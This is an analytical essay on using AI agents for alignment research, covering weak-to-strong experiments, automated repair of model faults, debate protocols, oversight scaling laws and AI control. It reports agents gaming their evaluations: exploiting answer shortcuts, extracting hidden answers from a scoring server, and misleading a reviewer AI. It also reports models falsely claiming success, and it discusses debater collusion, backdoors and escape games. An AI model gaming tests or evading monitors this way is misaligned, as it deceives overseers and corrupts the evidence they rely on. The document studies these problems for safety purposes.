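*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of AI agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision with almost no human direction. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising AIs more intelligent than themselves. A weak model takes the human's place and labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model is trained on those labels. The stronger model might copy the weak model's mistakes, or it might use the labels as hints, draw on what it already knows and outperform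 the weak model. Researchers want training methods that make it outperform the weak model by as much as possible.

The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a gap of 20 points. A student that scores 64.6% has recovered 4.6 of those points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97, and one that scores 58% has a PGR of −0.1 because it did worse than its teacher.

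The percentages in this example are made up, but the PGRs of 0.23 and 0.97 are real. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task in which a model judges chatbot replies, and reached a PGR of 0.23 at best. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task. Each had its own isolated workspace, and they shared a forum for findings, a store for code and a server that scored their submissions. They reached 0.97 within five days, or 800 agent-hours. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

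The researchers contributed little beyond the problem, the tools and a vague starting direction for each agent. The starting directions mattered, since agents without different ones soon converged on similar ideas. Anthropic's own summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that even these agents reached almost three times the human score. Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps made the results worse, because the agents could no longer try a small experiment before committing to a large one.

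The comparison favoured the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800, and they were tuning other people's methods while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so they could improve their work using the same test that judged it. Still, Leike's plan relied on this kind of advantage, and Anthropic suggests that sheer volume might make up for a lack of "research taste".

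The agents also cheated, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer.
- On a task that involved judging whether code was correct, agents ran the code and read off the result.
- Some agents trained many versions of a model from different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.
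- Some extracted the hidden answers from the scoring server. They submitted two sets of predictions that differed in a single example and looked at which one scored higher.

The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. The main result comes from the chat task, which they chose because it was harder to cheat on. Limiting submissions did little to prevent cheating unless the limit was extremely tight, at about ten over hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated.

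It is fairer to judge a research idea by whether it also works in other settings. On new data sets, the agents' best method scored 0.94 for mathematics and 0.47 for code, the latter about double the human result. Their second method scored 0.75 for mathematics but made the student worse at code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the model's score by half a point, which was within the noise. That method had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tried at full scale, although Anthropic's summary describes the one they tried as the most effective. The researchers suspect that they set up the trial poorly. They also concede that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

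In this case, human researchers were the bottleneck in finding a problem with a trustworthy score, but not in how fast ideas appeared and experiments ran. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a task unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

### Repairing known failures

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested AI agents on tasks closer to the everyday work of correcting models' behaviour. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to repair in small open models, including deception, power seeking, agreeing with users' false beliefs, obeying instructions hidden in documents, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the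 literature, proposed training methods and tested each one with about half an hour of training on a single chip.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the root. A method that scored 40%, 40% and 0% on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 27% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

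The agents made progress on all ten faults, and for each one their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, and mostly to Petri, a tool that tests a model in multi-turn adversarial conversations. This is better evidence of transfer than the weak-to-strong study offered. The variety of benchmarks seems to be part of the reason, since results did not generalise when agents optimised for only one.

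For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison. The people had one attempt each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so includes some luck. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. They did not seem to need an experienced person to direct them on problems like these.

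The agents cheated less than those in the earlier study, or at least the researchers caught less cheating. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score, which one described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Eight tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. The tighter rules probably helped, since the agents never saw the test questions and a reviewer read their code before every run. None of the methods the researchers reported came from a cheating attempt.

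The last experiment is the most relevant to the plan in which each AI helps to align a more capable one. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples, the agent raised the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after the company's full training, scored 72%. But the audit covered only the ten known faults, and the agent had been working to improve that score, while full training also has to deal with other faults.

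Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has nothing to work towards if nobody has built a test for a fault, and that new faults may appear first in the most capable models. Some may show up only when an AI works by itself for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. They warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Like Carlsmith, they expect the gap to be between work that people can score quickly and work that they cannot.

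### How sound results can add up to a false assessment

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) examine research that people cannot score. To isolate the problem, they assume that the AIs doing the research are not scheming and that an answer exists. They argue that the research could still convince everyone that a dangerous AI is safe.

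The problem comes from hard-to-check tasks, which have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is often wrong. Some tasks without a clear test are still easy to check. For example, nobody can define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one when they see it. It is much harder to judge from an honesty test how an AI will behave once it has real power. Developers cannot give a possibly dangerous AI that power to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how strong that evidence is.

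Combining the evidence is another task that is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming. The papers would be very reassuring if they were independent, but if they all rest on the same theory of how AIs behave, an error in that theory could undermine all ten.

As a made-up example, suppose that before reading the papers, a developer thinks there is an even chance that the new AI is scheming. An honest AI would pass all ten studies, and a scheming AI would have a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, a schemer passes all ten about once in a thousand times, so after ten passes the developer can put the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass every study. A schemer then passes all ten about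 10% of the time, and the chance that the new AI is scheming is about 9%, roughly ninety times as high. Even if every paper reported its own results correctly, the developer would underestimate the risk by treating the studies as independent.

Human researchers make the same mistake, and whole fields have pursued bad ideas for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an invisible substance, the aether, that carried light. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to be worse:

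- Developers train AIs on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss.
- AIs make unfamiliar mistakes. One might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.
- Copies of one AI share the same training and the same blind spots, so their errors go together more than those of separate people.
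- AIs produce more research than people have time to read carefully.

Later, AIs may also rely on arguments that no person can follow.

Some evidence suggests that current models pretend to succeed when they get stuck. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of cases. People can still catch many such errors. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect that AI research will contain more hidden errors than human research after review, but they do not measure whether it does. They propose experiments that could settle the question, such as hiding errors in a body of papers and seeing which ones reviewers find with AI assistance.

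Their argument is compatible with the successes of the two experiments, because in both, people chose the problem, built the measure and drew the conclusions. Human researchers invented PGR in 2023. Bowkis and colleagues place such work at an early stage of automation and worry more about a later stage, when AIs devise the measures as well. A subtle flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that optimised for it. Wen and colleagues found the agents' ideas much quicker to check than to come up with, which is encouraging, but they too expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results.

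Capability research also includes hard-to-check tasks, such as deciding which of a dozen promising directions deserves a month of computing time. But a capability team can usually try again after a bad decision, while a flawed safety case may leave no second chance. So even if an AI made mistakes at the same rate in both fields, they would do more damage in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train AIs on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or they could use methods such as debate between AIs to help people judge the hard ones. Neither yet has a good way of handling evidence whose errors are correlated.

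### How much faster capability research has become

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has estimated how much capability progress has sped up at Anthropic. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

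METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models rests mainly on an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less closely fitted to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

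Faster progress can come from buying more chips or hiring more people as well as from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

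METR's finding is good evidence that AI is speeding up capability research, but much weaker evidence that it isn't speeding up alignment research. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the two alignment experiments also found AI to be strong on tasks of that kind. There is no comparable estimate of how much AI has sped up alignment research, so anyone who cites the doubling as proof that alignment is falling behind is guessing at the rate for alignment.

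Some evidence suggests that AI's weakness in hard-to-check work also holds back capability research. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Bowkis and colleagues fear that AIs will choose the wrong measures in alignment research. If AIs are bad at this in both fields, the threat half of the argument should account for that weakness too.

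### Ability estimates in safety and business documents

An AI company has to describe the ability of its models both in safety reports, which explain why the risk is low, and in documents for investors, which describe how fast the company is moving. It could be tempted to quote a modest figure for that ability in the safety reports and an impressive one to investors.

Anthropic's statements in 2026 allow a partial check. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall acceleration could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated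 that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had criticised the February report more harshly, writing in May (METR, 2026) that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions that were too coarse.

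The threshold is important in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the evidence as showing that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

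These statements do not directly contradict one another. The August report described the models of July, while the November filings concerned future ones, and the threshold counts both observed and expected progress. The company also had a reason to word the filings cautiously, since companies that sell shares can be sued over risks they fail to disclose. But in the public safety report it rounded an uncertain estimate near 2 in the reassuring direction, and outside readers could see this only if they had access to the private version.

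Documents may also use the same number to measure different things. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what Anthropic meant when it treated a fourfold gain in staff productivity as consistent with its own experience. Strictly, this would mean AI helped the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. Even if staff wrote code four times as fast, the company's models might improve only twice as fast, because experiments take time and chips are scarce. Readers can compare a safety report with a prospectus only if each document gives the date of its estimate and explains what it measures.

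Neither the threshold nor METR's assessment requires Anthropic to estimate how much AI speeds up its safety research. If Anthropic expects AI to double the pace at which its models improve, it should be able to say how much it expects the same AI to speed up safety research. Without that estimate, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is planning for safety research to keep up with capability research.

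### One AI, two mixtures of work

Capability research can speed up more than alignment research even if AI is equally good at both. Suppose AI speeds up tenfold any work that people can score and leaves the rest at human speed. If 80% of capability research can be scored, a project that once took 100 weeks would take 28, with 20 weeks of work at human speed and 8 weeks of accelerated work. If only half of alignment research can be scored, a 100-week project would take 55. Capability research would then go about 3.6 times as fast as before, and alignment research about 1.8 times. These shares are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

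The experiments support this version of the asymmetry. They count against the stronger claim that alignment research as a whole must stay at human speed, because agents have already beaten human baselines on several alignment problems, cheaply and within days. They also don't support the idea that an AI able to build its successor would be useless for aligning it. A pessimist would need another reason to believe that, such as the AI being unwilling to help.

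A more capable AI would shorten the 5 weeks of alignment work that it already does quickly, but it would not shorten the other 50 unless people had grounds to trust its judgement on hard-to-check tasks. How much those 50 weeks matter depends on when developers need the work. Carlsmith hopes that developers can build the first top-level AI alignment researchers mainly through experiments, then leave most of the conceptual work to those AIs. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that every new model, including the first, needs an overall safety assessment, which is itself a hard-to-check task. Their argument is stronger, and Carlsmith half concedes the point when he calls a safety case partly conceptual. For now, people can still read the evidence and put the assessment together themselves, but this will get harder as the number of papers grows and the time between models shrinks.

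## Debate between AIs judged by a weaker overseer

Bowkis and colleagues suggest debate as one remedy for hard-to-check tasks. Two AIs argue over a question, each trying to win, in front of a judge less able than either of them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AIs on questions that people cannot judge unaided.

Unlike most safety plans, debate assumes that AI is equally capable in the threat and defence halves of the argument. The debaters can be two copies of one model that learn by playing against each other, so if the model gets better at defending false answers, it should also get better at exposing them. Anyone who expects an AI to be brilliant at deception and useless at oversight has to explain why a copy of it could not expose the deception. However, the copies might collude against the judge, and even if both try to win,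 their chances may differ because defending a false answer and refuting it are different tasks.

### One debate, move by move

Each debater states an answer, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The plan depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, and training should push both debaters towards it. Irving and colleagues stress that only experiments can establish whether the claim is true in a given setting.

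In their example, the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans back towards Alaska. Bob replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Alice cannot win by switching to Hawaii, because Bob only had to show that Bali was better than Alaska.

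The judge hears a single line of argument rather than every possible one, and each debater picks the reply that most weakens the other's case. Similarly, an amateur can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

### What a limited judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to illustrate how much debate could add to a judge's ability. They replace the human judge with a computer program that has limited time. Alone, the program can settle only questions it can answer within that time. If an AI proposes answers, the program can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, as with a sudoku. Adding a critic who can object lets the program settle harder questions, and each further round of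 debate lets it settle harder ones still.

If the number of rounds can grow moderately with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took an astronomically long time. One example is counting the prime numbers in a huge range.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must also say how many are in each half, and since the two figures have to add up to 26, at least one is false. She says 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, where there are 10. Bob challenges the second figure, Alice has to split that half again, and they continue until she claims that 91 is prime. The judge can check that 91 is 7 times 13. A range of 100 numbers needs at most seven splits, and a range of a trillion needs only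 about 40.

The judge's job is easy because the debaters do the hard computation. Bob has to know the true count in every range to tell which half to challenge. He can know this because the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The theorem therefore shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve, but it doesn't show that real AIs could play the game this well.

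The first experiment also did not address ability. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more". Many later experiments did the same by hiding a text from the judge.

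### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and this can favour the dishonest side even if both have the same amount, because that side can use an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 after experiments in which people debated physics questions. The dishonest side could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but the honest side could not find the error.

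*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number has factors, but the test doesn't reveal what they are. Alice claims it has none. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows at least one of these assertions is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number. Much of the internet's encryption relies on that being infeasible.

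Alice does not know where the flaw is either, but she does not need to, because she only has to divide up the range, while Bob has to search it. If Bob admits he cannot find the flaw, the judge may be unable to tell him apart from a dishonest critic casting vague doubt on a sound argument. A pessimist can therefore assume the two AIs are equally able and still expect the false answer to survive.

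An earlier remedy was to make the debaters write out their whole argument in a form a person could judge. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that under such rules an honest debater can win with limited computing power. The drawback, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, is that the version a person could judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI can reach the conclusion by a short route that only an AI can follow.

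### A critic that estimates instead of searching

The newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, changes the critic's job so that he no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right.
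4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge directly.

Alice earns a reward when she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. Suppose she splits a false claim into five subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob gives each a 20% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's figure is off by only 20 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by at most 4 percentage points. Under the older rules Bob would have had to find the false subclaim, but now Alice gains very little from hiding it.

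Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computing power. But how comparable depends on q, the number of subclaims at each step of the argument. The proof's limit on the computing power the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten. The guarantee of near-equal ability is therefore useful only if the debaters can argue with few subclaims at each step.

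To be sure of winning, the honest prover must also know the correct answer to every subclaim, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. If each of those results has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, errors will overturn the majority at most 4% of the time. But an argument that needs 100 claims to all be true will fail 63% of the time if each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong.

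If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it even when the conclusion is true. This makes the protocol less useful but does not let false answers through. In effect, the protocol restores the critic's chances of winning by letting some honest provers lose.

Stability was also the source of an error in the first version's main theorem. Three additional authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper is from July 2026.

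An AI may not learn a winning strategy even when one provably exists. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents to play prover-estimator games and found that the agents did not reliably learn the behaviour the theory rewards. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others settled into play that conveyed no information. An estimator that in principle has enough computing power may still estimate poorly after training.

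### A safety case that relies on debate

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to defend a longer chain of claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a chain for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The AI is slightly better than people at the research. It runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

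The case has four main claims: training has taught the AI to play the debate game well; an AI that plays well gives correct answers nearly all the time; it continues to do so during deployment because the developers keep training it through debate; and the company can tolerate the remaining errors. Only some of the assumptions behind these claims concern ability.

| Assumption | What it concerns |
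|---|---|
| The critic needs only moderately more computing power than the AI it criticises | Relative ability of the two debaters |
| The AI is not "extremely superhuman" and cannot manipulate its own training | An upper limit on the AI's ability |
| People judge the small final questions without large systematic errors | Ability of the human judges |
| The model that imitates those judges in training does not deliberately misrepresent them | Possibly an upper limit on that model's ability to scheme |
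| The debaters do not hold back good moves during training | Mainly willingness |
| Small errors in the subclaims do not change the answer | The type of question |
| A small number of errors cannot cause a disaster | The setting in which the AI works |

This case also depends on a range of ability in which an AI can find flaws in research of better than human quality but cannot steer its own training. The sketch assumes that this range exists, which Buhl and colleagues judge reasonable because the AI is only slightly superhuman. Manipulating one's own training may well be harder than criticising a paper, but they offer no measurements of either skill.

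Elsewhere, they assume the worst about the AI's ability as a precaution. They cannot tell which errors will go undetected in the debate, so they treat each error as if a perfectly competent saboteur had chosen it.

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could yet make a strong case of this kind. They say there is no method for showing that debaters are not holding back, which they describe as a major gap, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Both problems would remain even if the debaters were exactly matched in ability.

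### Separate ratings for each role

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how general ability translates into skill at overseeing and at evading oversight. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A player's chance of winning depends only on how far the player's rating is behind the opponent's:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(points behind ÷ 400))

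Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player 400 points behind wins 1 ÷ (1 + 10) of the time, or about 9%. A player 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

Engels and colleagues gave every AI a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For each game, they also rated it separately as the overseer (the "Guard") and as the AI that tries to evade the overseer ("Houdini"). They then plotted these role ratings against the general one. They modelled each role rating as staying flat while a player is too weak to play at all, rising in a straight line as general ability grows, and levelling off once more ability no longer helps.

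The slope of that line can matter more than the gap in general ability. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini have equal general ratings and equal role ratings, and the Houdini then gains 400 general points. If its role rating rises one point for each general point, the Guard's chance of winning falls to 9%. If it rises two points for each, the chance falls to 1%. If it doesn't rise at all, the chance stays at 50%.

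The four games they tested had quite different slopes.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer | Both roles improve, the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which debater is right | The judge improves and the debaters stay level | 51.7% |
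| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden malicious function | Both roles improve, the attacker's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor prevents a simulated escape | The monitor improves and the escaping AI stays level | 9.4% |

The judge's 51.7% accuracy in debate is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, even though it makes debate look far safer than the other games. Both debaters also count as the overseen side here, and the rating measures the judge against them rather than an honest critic against a liar.

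Wargames shows that a favourable slope is not enough for a weak monitor to win. A more capable AI was no better at escaping, but escaping was already so easy that the monitor usually lost. Backdoor Code had the most worrying slope because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked. This is less alarming than it sounds, since a working backdoor from a strong model was no harder to spot than one from a weak model.

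The success rates are for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that maximised the chance of this. A chain helps only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose a model's rating in each role rises one point for every point of general rating, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent with the same general rating. If the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher, the overseer wins 50% of the time in one step. If that gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. Without the initial advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

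These figures come from simple games between models from 2024 and 2025 that researchers had told to act as adversaries. The percentages are weak evidence about today's systems, but the experiment shows that general ability alone does not determine which side wins.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compare the abilities of critic and judge more directly in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They hid nothing from the judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. They scored the judges on how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions.

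| Debaters | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 |

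A bigger lead in general ability did not guarantee a bigger benefit. The smaller Qwen debater led its judge by 13 points and did not help it, while the larger one led by 9 points and helped a lot. The critic helped only where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where it did not help, the critic and judge were about equally good at this.

Every model was better at checking solutions than producing them, which fits the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But that advantage was not enough, because the judge could check solutions too, so the critic had to add something the judge could not already see.

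The judge also had to use the critic's claims, and judges in the successful pairings nearly always tested those claims themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. Because they tested only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis. They suggest that developers test whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, before relying on debate. These tests require problems with known answers, so on hard-to-check tasks developers would have to assume that the results carry over.

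People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than weaker AIs do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. About half of the people started with the wrong general belief. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but it did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. With several people's votes weighted and combined, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

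AI judges gave mixed results. In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human judges. Debate improved the human judges' accuracy, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time after hearing both sides, which is far less reliable than a safety case would need.

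Training can change how well debate works, because the debaters improve while the judge stays the same. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed Gemini model as the judge. With the judge alone, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6%. When the model also learned to act as a critic, the peak was 74.7%, and training with the correct answers gave 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers.

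The judge solved only 66.7% of the problems itself, but it helped train a model that surpassed it, with or without a critic. The critic mattered more later in training, when accuracy held up for much longer than it did without one. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes and accuracy fell. An even weaker judge failed sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

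In the same experiment, one model played both roles, yet the critic won almost every debate in early trials without a word limit. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words to keep the game balanced. With an obfuscated argument, the critic's opponent has the advantage instead. Which role has the advantage depends on the rules and the judge as well as on the debaters' ability.

Another approach is to rely less on the judge's ability. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two AI experts look for the source of their disagreement and allowed either to change its mind. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy this way, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. In a standard debate neither expert can concede, so the judge always has to choose between them, and a judge with no relevant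 ability can only guess. The judge's ability matters much less if the experts agree.

The collaborative method can work with a less able judge than standard debate needs, but only if the experts are honestly trying to find the truth, which Jiang and colleagues assume. They argue that a dishonest expert would be a problem for standard debate as well. The collaborative method depends more on the experts' honesty, though, because they can settle on a wrong answer together, while a debater has a reason to expose an opponent's lie.

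## Using an untrusted AI under restrictions

Debate fails if both AIs work against the judge. AI control is a safety approach designed for that kind of hostility. Developers give useful work to a capable AI that might be scheming, and restrict and watch it closely enough that it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Alignment research, by contrast, aims for an AI that would not want to do harm. Redwood Research proposed AI control as a research programme, and *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?* describes the programme's starting point as the "conservative assumption" that AIs are misaligned and actively scheming.

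Leike gives two reasons for the approach in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*. Developers could use an AI, perhaps for alignment research, before they knew how to align it well enough to trust it. They would also have a safeguard in case an AI they did trust was less aligned than they thought. Leike thinks the safeguard is worth having but doubts that control can justify relying on an untrusted AI.

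### Cautious and hopeful assumptions

The control argument sounds pessimistic throughout, but several of its assumptions are hopeful.

| Assumption | Kind | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The untrusted AI is hostile | Cautious | The restrictions cost effort for nothing |
| It will make the best attack open to it | Cautious | The restrictions are stricter than necessary |
| Developers know roughly how good that attack could be | Hopeful | Nobody knows how large the safety margin is |
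| The trusted overseer is on the developers' side | Hopeful | The untrusted AI may be working unwatched |
| The untrusted AI's work is worth having | Hopeful | The arrangement is safe but pointless |

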